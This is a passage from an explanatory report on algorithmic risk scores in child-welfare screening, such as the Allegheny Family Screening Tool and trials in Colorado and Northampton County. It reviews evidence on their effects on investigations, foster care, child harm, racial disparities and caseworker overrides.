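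The effects were small. When the score was available, teams screened in 3.6 fewer of every 100 referrals before any adjustment. After full adjustment, teams with the score screened in about 4 fewer of every 100 referrals at the lowest risk level, a difference that could be due to chance, but about 5 more at the second-highest level and 2 more at the highest. Haim and Vaithianathan report that the tool reduced investigations of lower-risk families and moved some of the rest to a less intrusive type of assessment. These effects were strongest in the first months and then faded, even as supervisors consulted the score more often. They suggest that staff had either learned from the score or come to disregard it.

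Even these findings are shaky, because the largest reductions come from comparing referrals where the supervisor looked at the score with those where the supervisor did not, and supervisors could choose when to look. Comparing referrals by whether the score was available avoids that problem, but after adjustment the largest reduction is about 4 per 100 referrals, compared with about 9 in the first comparison.

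More basically, the researchers couldn't use the difference-in-differences design described in the abstract. According to the limitations section, the timestamps were too unreliable to tell morning sessions from afternoon ones before the launch. After the launch, morning teams, who had the score, screened in 48% of the children, and afternoon teams screened in 37%, although the average risk score was the same. This could mean that the tool increased investigations, but morning teams may always have investigated more. A difference-in-differences study would subtract any such earlier difference, which can't be measured here.

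Vaithianathan helped develop the AFST, so a paper reporting such weak effects at least doesn't look like advocacy. Its findings are also consistent with what happened in Allegheny, where the lasting changes were among referrals under the high-risk protocol. A score that workers can ignore seems to change their decisions slightly and briefly, while a default seems to change them more. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could presume that high-scoring referrals need an investigation and require a team to give reasons for an override. That would probably give the model more influence over decisions, including when it is wrong.

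### Tools used during investigations

If investigators cause most of the unwarranted disparity in foster care, a tool that informs their decisions might have a larger effect than one used at the hotline. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) studied such tools in 121 counties in eight states, using records of more than a million investigations. The most common was Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which estimates the chance that an agency will substantiate another allegation about the same child within 12 months. If the chance is above 50%, the caseworker typically re-examines the evidence in depth and a supervisor reviews the file separately.

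Eiermann matched each investigation after a county adopted its tool with earlier investigations in the same county. The children were close in age and had the same race, gender, type of allegation and history of substantiated maltreatment. Substantiations fell by about 1% overall, with a decline among Black and Hispanic children and no significant change among White children. But they rose among children whom the tools would rate as high-risk, who were especially likely to come from families on public assistance.

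This last result, which an evaluation of race alone would have missed, gives some support to Eubanks's argument that these systems burden the poor. The fall among Black and Hispanic children counts against the claim that the systems inevitably widen racial gaps.

The study covers far more places than the research on Allegheny, but its design is weaker in that it leaves out counties that never adopted a tool. Eiermann excluded them on the ground that they differed from the others in too many ways for a fair comparison. The estimates adjust for steady trends over time, local poverty and agency funding, and Eiermann checked for a sudden change around the date of adoption. Even so, if a state retrained its investigators when it bought the software, the effect of the training would look like an effect of the software. The results may not apply to rural areas, because the federal data do not identify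 counties with fewer than 1,000 reports a year, which excluded most of the 335 counties that had used such tools.

A fall in substantiations is also ambiguous, because investigators may have cleared more innocent parents or missed more neglect. Repeat substantiations are a better test, because many of these tools are meant partly to help agencies prevent further maltreatment by identifying the children most likely to experience it. Eiermann found that after counties adopted a tool, children were no less likely to have another substantiated allegation within 12 months.

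## Randomised trials of the scores

A randomised trial can separate a tool's effect from that of other changes made at the same time, because workers see scores for randomly chosen families while the rest of the office's routine stays the same. Researchers have run such trials in two Colorado counties and in Northampton County, Pennsylvania.

### Hiding half the scores in a Colorado county

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, studied one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. Three or four teams met there each weekday morning to screen new referrals. Each team had about five workers, who read out the caller's account, looked up the family's records and talked until they all agreed on what to do. They sent an investigator in about 30% of cases.

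A group led by Vaithianathan built the tool, a LASSO model with the same target as the AFST, from some 500,000 older records. The display listed every child's score and showed the highest most prominently. It also showed how often removal followed each score: less than 0.5% of the time for a 1, 14% for a 15 and 48% for a 20.

When a household first came up, the software randomly decided whether the team could see its scores. The team could see them for about half the households, and the same screen showed none for the others. A household kept its assignment if somebody reported it again. Teams could ignore the tool, but when they had the score, they wrote it in their notes at least 73% of the time. Investigators did not have access to the score.

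In the first months, the developers accidentally overwrote some of the random assignments, so Grimon and Mills left out 238 children. The repair also made the software randomise siblings separately if the records listed no mother, and show the team the scores if any sibling was assigned to the group with scores. Three siblings therefore had only a one-in-eight chance of landing in the control group. The analysis corrects for this, and the two groups look alike on a long list of characteristics. A further 80 children moved from the control group to the group with scores during the trial. The final sample was 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals.

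### Fewer hospital visits

Most research on these tools relies on the agency's own records. Grimon and Mills instead linked the children to statewide hospital records and counted six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment in other research. They started counting 30 days after the referral, because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's appointment.

They combined the six counts into a harm index. For each kind of visit, they took the child's count, subtracted the control group's average and divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the counts vary. They then averaged the six results and rescaled the average so that the control group had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This gives rare events a lot of weight. Suppose children average 0.5 urgent visits, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 0.01 visits for diagnosed maltreatment, with a standard deviation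 of 0.1. A child with two urgent visits is 1 standard deviation above the average for urgent visits, but a child with one maltreatment visit is almost 10 standard deviations above the average for maltreatment visits.

| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent or other high-priority | 54.3 | −6.9 (13%) | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 (21%) | 0.07 |
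| Emergency visit that ordinary care could have prevented | 13.7 | −1.6 (12%) | 0.34 |
| Drug use or exposure | 7.9 | −3.4 (44%) | 0.06 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −0.2 (16%) | 0.59 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 (34%) | 0.14 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect. All six counts fell, but none had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The harm index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046, just under the threshold. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 higher on the index than those who didn't.

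Grimon and Mills also chose the index late. According to the AEA RCT Registry (2020), where they recorded their plans, they settled on their detailed hospital measures in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the records, without saying how they would combine them. Other ways of combining them also show less harm, with p-values from about 0.045 to 0.10. The headline result, a fall in injury hospitalisations, has shrunk from 32% in the abstract in the American Economic Association's *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024) to 29% in the 2025 version of the paper and 21% in the current one.

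Much of the effect comes from a few children with extreme values on the harm index. About 1.5% of the control group were among the worst 1% of the whole sample, and the score reduced that share by 60%, or about 20 children. Grimon and Mills hadn't planned this comparison in advance. One child was 29 standard deviations above the mean, enough to shift the average of a group of 2,100 by 0.014 standard deviations, more than a quarter of the estimated effect. When Grimon and Mills recorded only whether a child had each kind of visit, not how many, the reduction was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

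Other checks support the result. Reshuffling the assignments at random rarely produced a difference as large as the real one, so the extreme cases alone don't explain it. For 11% of the children assigned to the score, the system failed when the team tried to look it up, and those children did no better than the control group. Less urgent hospital visits didn't fall, which counts against the idea that families were avoiding hospitals. The tool probably protected some children, though the true effect may well be smaller than 21%. The trial is still the strongest evidence that showing workers a score can prevent harm, because it assigned children at random and used records that the agency doesn't write.

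### Why the score could help when teams didn't follow it

Teams with the score investigated no more families overall than teams without it, and no more of the children with high scores. Both groups investigated low-scoring children about as often as high-scoring ones. This is partly because state rules require an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse within the family, even if the family has no history. The rules also bar an investigation if the caller describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect, whatever the score. In addition, 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

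The tool must therefore have helped teams choose among children with similar scores. For example, a team might have ten referrals that all score 18, of which it will investigate three. Without the score, it might pick the three families with the longest files. A team that sees the score already knows that all ten have long files, so it might instead look for the three in which something has recently gone wrong.

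Two results fit this account. When teams had the score, the children whose referrals they closed had a harm index 0.06 lower, although the p-value is only a little below 0.10. Because nobody investigated these children, the difference suggests that the teams were better at recognising who was safe. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they investigated when teams had the score, compared with 6% in the control group.

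Grimon and Mills think the score gave teams more time to discuss what was happening now, because it summarised the family's history in one number. The share of discussions whose notes mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63%, and the share with words about time or urgency, such as "new" and "prior", rose from 65% to 69%. If a team using the score had screened Owen's referral, the 18 next to Leah's name might have prompted someone to ask where she was living and what had changed since her year in foster care. The benefits were also concentrated in harder cases, such as those where the team's notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

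This is plausible, but the changes in the notes are small, and the researchers chose which words to count. A tool that lists every child's score could lead a note-taker to mention siblings without improving anyone's judgment. The size of the effect is also a problem. Only 30% of the children were investigated, so if better-chosen investigations produced the whole reduction of 0.05, they must have prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm per child investigated. That is over a third of the gap between children who entered foster care and those who didn't, which seems a large gain from better discussion at a morning meeting.

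The trial also does not establish that the prediction itself helped, because a plain summary of the family's history might have worked as well. The original plan could have tested this, because one group of teams would have seen which records raised or lowered the risk without seeing any score. The partner organisation asked the researchers to drop that group for practical reasons.

### Disparities in harm and in investigations

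Without the tool, Black and Hispanic children, girls and children from families on food stamps had higher scores on the harm index than other children. The estimated gaps were 55% to 82% smaller with the tool, but none of these reductions is statistically significant (p-values range from 0.10 for girls to 0.55 for Black children). Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, but Grimon and Mills traced it to a software error and withdrew it.

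They also offer a Bayesian analysis, which updates a prior belief with the data. They assume at the start that every effect from a 200% reduction in a gap to a 200% increase is equally likely. With this prior, they can mostly rule out that the tool widened the gaps by ethnicity, sex or income. Someone who initially expected a small effect would learn much less from the same data.

The result on racial gaps in investigations is more striking, but only 170 of the 4,681 children (about 4%) were recorded as Black. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores about 43 percentage points more often than others in that range. With the tool, the gap almost vanished. But some groups in this comparison contained as few as 23 children, and the preregistered analysis gives a smaller, statistically insignificant change. The trial therefore gives only tentative support to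 ACF's claim that these models can reduce disparities.

### The tool without the workers

The trial had no group in which the score alone determined which children the county investigated, because state law wouldn't allow it. Grimon and Mills instead used the control group to estimate what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

Where this rule would have made the same decision as the team, the hospital records show what happened. Where the team investigated a child whom the rule would have left alone, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, an assumption that favours the tool. Where the rule would have investigated a child whom the team left alone, they subtracted a range of hypothetical benefits from the child's harm.

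Teams with the score did better than this rule unless an investigation prevents about a full standard deviation of harm, which is implausibly large. But the difference could be due to chance, so the paper's conclusion that people with the tool would outperform the tool alone is stronger than its evidence on children's health supports. The evidence on equity is firmer in one respect, because the rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams working without the score.

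Another estimate bears on Allegheny's high-risk protocol. When the Colorado teams couldn't see the score, children who scored 20 and whose referrals were closed later had a harm index almost 0.6 above average. When the teams could see it, the index was only 0.1 above average, although the p-value for the difference is 0.07. A default of investigating every child who scored 20 might therefore have caught danger before the county had the tool, but it would have added much less once teams could see the scores. In Allegheny, by contrast, the lasting changes came from referrals with a default. The Colorado teams may have been able to use a score without a rule attached because they had several people and time to argue.

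### More foster care in Northampton County

In Northampton County, supervisors saw the score later in the process, when deciding which investigations needed closer scrutiny. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation there, covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Some supervisors' case records came with a score and others did not. With the score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later maltreatment referrals fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

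Public descriptions of what the model predicts differ somewhat. When the county commissioned the tool, it promised a score for the long-term likelihood of "future involvement by child welfare", according to The Valley Ledger's *Centre for Social Data Analytics to develop a Decision Aid Tool*. In LehighValleyNews.com's *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate*, officials later described a narrower target, placement outside the home within a year, with a chance of about 1% for the lowest band and 38% for the highest. Jason Baron told StateScoop that a high score means a child is very likely to be removed "two years later". The time window is unclear, but the target in both recent accounts is placement, so this model uses the same kind of proxy as the AFST.

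LehighValleyNews.com also reports that, at the screening stage, a supervisor didn't have to read the file if the screener wanted to close a referral and the score was 8 or less. This saves time, but it removes the second reader from the cases where old records would not show a danger that began last week.

### Whether a score can cause the removal it predicts

The Northampton model predicts foster care, and supervisors who saw its highest scores placed more children in foster care. Baron told StateScoop that the tool is only a nudge to pay attention to a family, not an instruction to remove anyone. But the trial shows that showing staff a score can make the event it predicts more common. Whether that is a fault depends on why the extra placements happened.

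The score may have alerted supervisors to danger they would otherwise have missed. It may have brought forward placements that would have happened anyway, in which case the control group would catch up over the following year or two. Or it may have made supervisors more suspicious of parents who posed no particular danger. All three would produce the same initial rise in placements and make the model look accurate.

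Suppose that, of 100 children in the highest band, 38 would enter foster care if nobody saw the score, and 45 do when supervisors see it. An analyst who looks only at the second figure will conclude that the model underestimated the risk. If the county refits the model on these records, the new model will give more weight to whatever the 45 families have in common, such as a parent's past treatment for depression. More families with that history will then score high, even if the families have not changed, and supervisors may place more of their children in foster care.

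A control group protects against this for as long as the county keeps one. The 38 is still visible among children whose supervisors saw no score, so the county can use those children to test and refit the model. It loses that evidence once every supervisor sees every score. Allegheny limits the problem differently, by not showing the score to investigators. Northampton lacks that safeguard because it uses the tool during investigations.

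The fall in later referrals suggests that some of the extra placements and services helped, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Children in foster care no longer live with their parents, so most of the reports that people would have made about them at home disappear, whether or not the children had been in danger. Services could also have reduced referrals by making homes safer, which would be a real gain. Hospital records like those in Colorado and a separate analysis of the children who stayed at home would help to distinguish these explanations.

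### Douglas County, and why the results differ

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman evaluated Douglas County's tool in a trial the county began in 2019. Their abstract for the American Economic Association says they tested whether the score changed decisions to investigate, the time teams spent on those decisions, later referrals and foster care. Grimon and Mills report that the trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. COVID-19 disrupted the trial, and the sample was too small to detect effects on what later happened to children.

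The trial's design made such effects harder to find. It randomly assigned which teams had the tool on which days, so a family was randomised again every time someone reported it. With an even chance each time, a family with three referrals would have a seven-in-eight chance that a team would see its score at least once. Nearly all the families with the most referrals would therefore have had some exposure to the tool, leaving few unexposed families to compare them with. Grimon and Mills avoided this by keeping each household in its original group.

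| | Colorado county (Grimon and Mills) | Northampton County (Baron and colleagues) | Douglas County (Fitzpatrick and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Screening teams | Supervisors of investigations | Screening teams |
| Investigations | No change in the overall rate | Took place before the score could matter | Some change |
| Foster care | No detectable change | Rose for the highest-risk children | Trial too small to tell |
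| Later outcomes | Fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment | Fewer referrals | Trial too small to tell |

The difference is probably due in large part to when staff see the score. A screening team can only decide whether someone visits, and in the Colorado county only about 3% of the children it investigated entered foster care within 90 days. An investigation supervisor is much closer to the decision to remove a child, so a warning at that point can change placements directly.

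The Colorado trial also can't rule out an effect on removals. It had only about a 20% chance of detecting a real 15% change in removals. About 3.5% of the control group entered foster care, so a change that large would involve roughly 14 children in the group with scores. Northampton's trial had about as many children, but foster care placement is more common once an investigation is under way, which makes a change easier to detect.

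The outcomes are harder to reconcile. In Colorado, hospital visits fell, but later referrals fell by only 5%, which could be chance. Grimon and Mills argue that referrals are a noisy measure of harm because they depend on who happens to see the child. They note that later reports from the police, which agencies often substantiate, fell by 12.5%, while reports from schools rose by 7.6%, though neither change is statistically significant. If they are right, the fall in referrals in Northampton is also weaker evidence that children were safer. Otherwise, the small drop in Colorado is evidence against their own trial having made children safer, since safer children should eventually attract fewer reports.

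The small effects on the number of investigations in both Colorado trials are unsurprising. Haim and Vaithianathan found only modest, fading changes in their non-random comparison, and transcripts of Douglas County's meetings show workers passing over scores in the middle of the range. The larger Colorado trial also shows that the number of investigations can stay the same while their value to children changes.

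### The cost to families that no trial measured

None of the three trials measured what a needless investigation does to a parent. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that investigations can be intrusive and traumatic, but their registered outcomes include a group headed "False negatives" and none for false positives. Their closest measure is the share of investigations that substantiate an allegation. They report no change in the level of any kind of intervention, including substantiated investigations, so their results give no sign that fewer families went through an investigation that found nothing.

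Their mathematical model of screening and their cost-benefit estimate have the same omission. In the model, a child suffers harm only when workers underestimate the risk, and overestimating it only uses up the agency's time and money. The cost-benefit estimate counts at least $62,500 in public savings for each of about 20 children spared maltreatment, or $1.25 million, against about $280,000 to build and run the tool for two years. It includes nothing for a parent who misses work to meet an investigator or a child who becomes afraid of being taken away.

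The hospital records capture part of the harm that a pointless investigation can do to children. If a teenager self-harmed because of one and went to hospital, the visit would count in the index, and the total effect would be smaller. Fear, shame and trouble at school would not appear unless they led to a hospital visit. The researchers had also planned to examine truancy and test scores, but they couldn't get the school records.

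Leaving out the harm to parents matters more in Northampton, where the score led to more placements, than in Colorado, where the tool didn't increase the number of investigations. If some of the children placed in Northampton would have been safe at home, they and their parents suffered far greater harm than a needless visit, yet their placements would count as successes if judged by the number of later referrals. In a trial that already has a control group, researchers could measure that harm by interviewing parents or using records of their health and employment.

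## How caseworkers use and override the scores

If the AFST overestimates the risk in Ruth's home, only the screener and the supervisor can stop the score from leading to a needless investigation. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the tool as a support for professional judgment, not a replacement. But staff judgment protects a family only if staff can recognise a wrong score and feel free to override it. For about two and a half years after the launch, a software fault created an accidental test of this.

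### The fault that produced wrong scores

The AFST draws a family's records from the county's databases at the time of screening. Some of these queries wrongly returned zero, so a parent with four past referrals could be scored as having none. The county didn't fix the fault until February 2019, as Lingwei Cheng and Chouldechova explain in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022). (A different Cheng, Hao-Fei, led the simulation of the AFST deciding alone.) Screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could open the correct records. The displayed score was usually right or nearly right, and most errors were underestimates.

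De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the scores that the correct records would have produced. They found that screeners did not rely on the displayed score alone. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated families in the first group were later offered services, compared with 15% in the second.

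If the query had missed Leah's year in foster care, the screener would have seen a 12 instead of an 18. Leah's file would still have listed the placement, so a screener who read it would have had reason to distrust the 12.

The county cites this research as evidence that its staff don't rely too heavily on the tool, and it is persuasive on that point. It is weaker evidence that staff combined the score with their own judgment, because a screener who read the files and never looked at the score would have produced the same pattern. Investigators presumably read the same family histories, so the figures on services aren't a fully independent check.

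De-Arteaga and colleagues reply that staff did change their decisions when the AFST arrived. The early version of the high-risk protocol put a "mandatory screen-in" flag on referrals with a removal score of 18 or more. Among referrals that should have had the flag, the share that staff investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. But staff investigated these referrals at about the same rate whether the flag appeared or the fault had hidden it, so the flag can't easily explain the rise. In a later paper with the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova point out that most of these referrals still displayed fairly high scores. They also suggest that the launch made staff pay more attention to family history in general. The county's other changes at the launch, such as new rules on field screens, may also have contributed.

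### False alarms were harder to catch

A score that is too high would hurt Ruth, and the evidence on that error is thinner and less reassuring. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated 66% of all referrals that displayed the mandatory flag, but 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. They took this as a sign that staff could recognize a false alarm. However, the wrongly flagged families had lower correct scores, so staff would probably have investigated fewer of them anyway.

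A fairer comparison is with similar families who had no flag. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison in their later paper, with only 41 wrongly flagged referrals. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with the mistaken flag as without it, and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other information contradicts it. The p-value was 0.02, above the strict threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set, so they call the result only a hint.

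Cheng and Chouldechova found a similar imbalance in 14,475 referrals. They compared referrals with the same displayed score and similar allegations, ages and family sizes. Staff were about 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. When it was too high, they were less likely to investigate, but by under 4 points. The researchers suggest that staff would rather investigate needlessly than miss a child in danger, and that overestimates are harder to recognise.

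The way the fault worked may also explain part of this. When the software lost a bad history, a screener could see that the score didn't match the file. But the score could also be too high because the software had lost a record that would have lowered it. Few screeners would think to look for a recorded neurotic disorder, which lowers the score according to *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022).

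So the people in the process were better at protecting children from a falsely low score than at protecting families from a falsely high one. The fault was also unusually easy to catch, since the correct information was in the file. If a caseworker recorded something false about Ruth years ago, the score would reflect the same mistake, and checking it against the file would not reveal the problem.

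### Race, poverty and the same scores

Fogliato and colleagues also compared decisions about whom to investigate, before and after the launch, with a hypothetical rule that investigates the highest-scoring referrals and keeps the total number of investigations the same. The 2022 simulation didn't hold that total constant.

| Share of referrals screened in | Before the AFST | Workers with the AFST | AFST alone |
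|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Child in a high-poverty neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| No child in a high-poverty neighbourhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was 9 points both before and after the launch, and would have been 15 points if caseworkers had always followed the score. The gap between richer and poorer neighbourhoods seems to have fallen from 5 points to 1, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect of the tool on either gap. Their data end in December 2017, so this finding doesn't contradict the narrowing that Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated over a longer period.

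Workers responded to the score in much the same way for all families but also weighed other things, so the smaller gap didn't come from overriding scores more readily for Black families. Among referrals with the same correct score and the same types of allegation, the odds that workers would open an investigation were still about 1.5 times as high if a Black child was involved, and the AFST didn't change this.

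Cheng and Chouldechova offer a more favourable explanation. In their data, staff investigated Black children about 3.5 percentage points more often than White children with the same displayed score. But the fault had lowered Black children's scores more often, so their correct scores tended to be higher than those of White children with the same displayed score. The difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for the fault. After the county repaired the software, a gap of 5.5 points reappeared at equal scores, but it shrank to less than 1 point when they compared referrals with similar allegations and family details.

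These later figures suggest that screeners weren't treating otherwise similar reports differently because of race, but the reports themselves may still have been unfair. If a teacher describes a messy kitchen as "neglect" in a Black home and doesn't mention an equally messy one in a White home, adjusting for the type of allegation hides that difference in treatment.

### Experienced and newer screeners

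De-Arteaga and colleagues thought staff might have caught so many wrong scores because they had learned the job before there was a score. That would be worrying, because every new employee now learns with the AFST on the screen. By 2021, only four of the nine screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed were sure they had ever done the job without it.

Cheng and Chouldechova tested this idea on 28,736 referrals that 76 screeners handled between December 2016 and the end of 2019. Eleven worked regularly both before and after the launch, and 16 regular screeners joined later. The other 49 were mostly temporary staff, who handled about a quarter of the referrals.

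The experienced screeners investigated more families at almost every score. The newer regular staff followed the score a little more closely. For otherwise similar referrals, each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points with an experienced screener and 1.1 with a newer one. From a score of 1 to a score of 20, the chance rose by about 15 percentage points with experienced screeners and 21 with newer ones.

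The groups did not clearly differ in how well they compensated for wrong scores. This is mildly good news for an agency with high staff turnover, but it comes from only 27 regular screeners who shared an office. A newcomer could ask an experienced colleague about a strange score, and that help will disappear as the older staff leave. The study also measures how closely people agreed with the score, not whether they were right, so it doesn't show which group made better decisions.

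### How often supervisors override the high-risk protocol

The most direct published figure, from the county's 2019 evaluation summary, implies that staff overrode the default in about 39% of the referrals marked for automatic screen-in. Other counts from the early years are somewhat lower: 37% implied by Cheng and Chouldechova's data, 34% implied by De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, and about a quarter in a 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which cites an early study. The 2024 summary gives no current rate and says only that supervisors override the defaults "regularly".

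Overrides have probably become less common since then. Investigations under the high-risk protocol rose in the second evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, and workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they disagreed with the tool less than they used to.

A high override rate shows that supervisors have discretion, but not that they use it well. Suppose 100 referrals have the highest score, and 35 of them would lead to foster care if the county investigated. A supervisor closes 40 of the 100 without an investigation. If the supervisor picks the 40 at random, about 14 of them would have led to foster care. If the supervisor knows something useful that the model leaves out, the number might be 4. The override rate is 40% in both cases. To tell them apart, a county would have to follow the families it did not investigate and publish what happened to them.

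### What teams said when they saw the score

Most studies infer workers' reasoning from their decisions, but Eiermann and colleagues obtained recordings of 41 screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, from the early days of the county's tool. The transcripts cover 207 referrals, some of which were randomly assigned to teams that could see the score. The teams read the family's history and the new report, then discussed the case. Those who could see the score were supposed to open it only after reaching an initial view.

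When the score matched that view, they accepted it and moved on. The researchers found no case of anyone criticising a score that agreed with the team. The teams ignored scores in the middle of the range. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another found such scores useless. Allegheny's screeners had the same complaint about scores from roughly 10 to 14. A middling score is still informative, because it means the records alone don't point strongly either way. But the teams had to answer yes or no, and they never discussed the percentages, shown on the same screen, for how often removal followed each score.

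Teams talked longest when a score surprised them, and they mostly looked for reasons it was wrong. They thought the tool gave too much weight to old records and missed recent events, such as a divorce that had set off a parent's drinking. They suspected that certain facts, especially alcohol use, inflated the score even if they posed no danger to the child. They also pointed to things the tool couldn't take into account, such as whether the caller was trustworthy or whether a social worker was already visiting.

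Many of these objections are reasonable. A model that doesn't read the current report can't distinguish a parent who drinks at home from one who drives a child while drunk. But the teams applied their doubts selectively. During one of their guessing games, a worker predicted an 8 and learned that the score was 15. After hearing that the family had little history, the worker decided to "stick with 8". In another case, a team closed a referral that alleged physical and supervisory neglect and had a score of 19. One member reasoned that the child had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces", and had eventually made it home from school.

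A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In the first, a team had planned to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. When the team saw the score of 16, one member argued that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the second, the team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had another open referral. After seeing a score of 20, they alerted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a joint investigation. In both cases, the score led people to reconsider evidence they already had.

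Across all the decisions, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between the score and whether the team called for an investigation. The sample is too small to rule one out, and the odds of investigation could be up to about 1.8 times as high for a score ten points higher. The workers were also new to the tool and knew that researchers were recording them. Still, the result fits the small, fading effects that Haim and Vaithianathan found in a western county.

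Workers may dismiss a correct warning. Before Douglas County had the tool, staff closed many referrals that would have received top scores and involved children who later entered foster care. If teams explain away a score of 19 as easily as they seem to in the transcripts, showing them the score won't prevent many of these mistakes. Asking teams for an opinion before showing them the score keeps it from dominating the discussion, but it also gives them an opinion to defend once they see the score.

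### What makes an override useful

A screener who wants to correct a score needs some idea of what went into it. Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing Allegheny's screeners and supervisors. They found that most knew very little about what went into the scores, even after years of using the tool daily. One screener asked the interviewer how it worked. The county had told staff little because it feared they would adjust the data they entered to get the score they wanted.

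Staff therefore experimented by betting on scores, or by running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. They were right about some inputs, such as the effect of many past referrals. But they believed that every extra person in a report raised the score, when a larger number of children lowers it slightly. Some thought the allegation made no difference, although the model has used the allegation's broad category since 2018. A screener who misunderstands an input may correct for a bias the score doesn't have.

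The secrecy didn't fully prevent manipulation either. One worker correctly guessed that the allegation type affected the score, and was careful not to list too many allegations if that might raise it unfairly. Telling staff which records contributed most to a score would help them check it, but De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest it might also encourage them to trust that short list and stop reading the file. No study of the AFST has tested this possibility.

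Checking also takes time. An Allegheny screener spends 25 to 35 minutes on an average referral, including the call and the written report. The Douglas County teams averaged 12 minutes and spent only about three of those on the family's history. One Allegheny screener admitted following the score more often when in a hurry. An agency that buys a tool to save staff time may therefore lose some of the checking that is supposed to make the tool safe.

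Staff must also be able to disagree without being blamed for it. The county says they always have this discretion, but several workers interviewed by Kawakami and colleagues felt pressure not to use it "too often". An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff had overridden the protocol, and some supervisors said they had approved investigations against their own judgment. One screener said that the tool had never changed a recommendation, but then switched from closing a referral to investigating it while a researcher was watching, because the score was high, though not high enough to trigger the protocol.

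Supervisors must write an explanation for every override of the high-risk protocol. The designers wanted this step to make people think, and the explanations could also have helped the county find faults in the model. But workers said that when they reported a doubtful score, they either heard nothing or were told why the score was right. Some gave up reporting them. During the years of the software fault, a screener who complained that a score looked too low might well have been right.

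These incentives push staff towards investigating. A supervisor who overrides a score of 18 must give written reasons, which will be on file if the child is later hurt. A supervisor who accepts the default writes nothing, and if the investigation finds no problem, the family bears the burden. The county could reduce this imbalance by reviewing some of the defaults that supervisors accept as well as those they override. Dropping the reviews would be a mistake, since the Douglas County transcripts show how easily people can find reasons to dismiss a good warning.

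Pressures unrelated to the score also influence staff decisions. One Allegheny supervisor closed a referral that scored 13, partly to spare overworked caseworkers. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), an ethnographic study of a Wisconsin agency that used two algorithms, describes staff under pressure from legislation and their own organisation, amid tensions with the courts. Such workers may be formally allowed to override a score but have little freedom to do so.

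Above all, the worker needs information that the model lacks. Allegheny's screeners had some, and closed a high-scoring referral after learning that the score included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. They investigated a low-scoring one because the caller described a worrying visitor, a relative the model couldn't take into account. They also recognised repeated reports from parents fighting over custody, which can raise a score without any change in the child's safety. Such knowledge may be why, in the Colorado trial, people with the score seemed to do better than the score alone would have, though that difference could be due to chance.

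The screeners got most of this information by telephone, from callers and others connected to the case. In Owen's case, Mark is home with the children at night. This is the fact most likely to show that the score of 18 is a false alarm, but a screener can't learn it from the teacher or the county's databases.

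## What families are told and whether they can challenge a score

Ruth could tell the county that Mark is home with the children at night, but she can't object to a score she has never heard of. Contestability, a family's practical ability to challenge a judgment, involves six steps: learning that a score exists, seeing it, finding out what produced it, correcting the records behind it, getting someone to reconsider the decision, and getting a remedy if the decision did harm. A county that blocks an early step usually blocks the later ones.

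### Ruth's case under Allegheny County's rules

The county publishes the evaluations it commissioned and descriptions of the AFST, so Ruth could read about the tool if she knew to look. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer who defends parents, told the Associated Press for its 2022 investigation of the AFST that a lot of people didn't know the county used it. Some of Frank's clients had asked whether the county was watching them because they used public assistance, and Frank couldn't tell them.

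If the supervisor closes Owen's referral, Ruth may never learn that anyone called. If an investigator visits, she will learn about the report but not the score.

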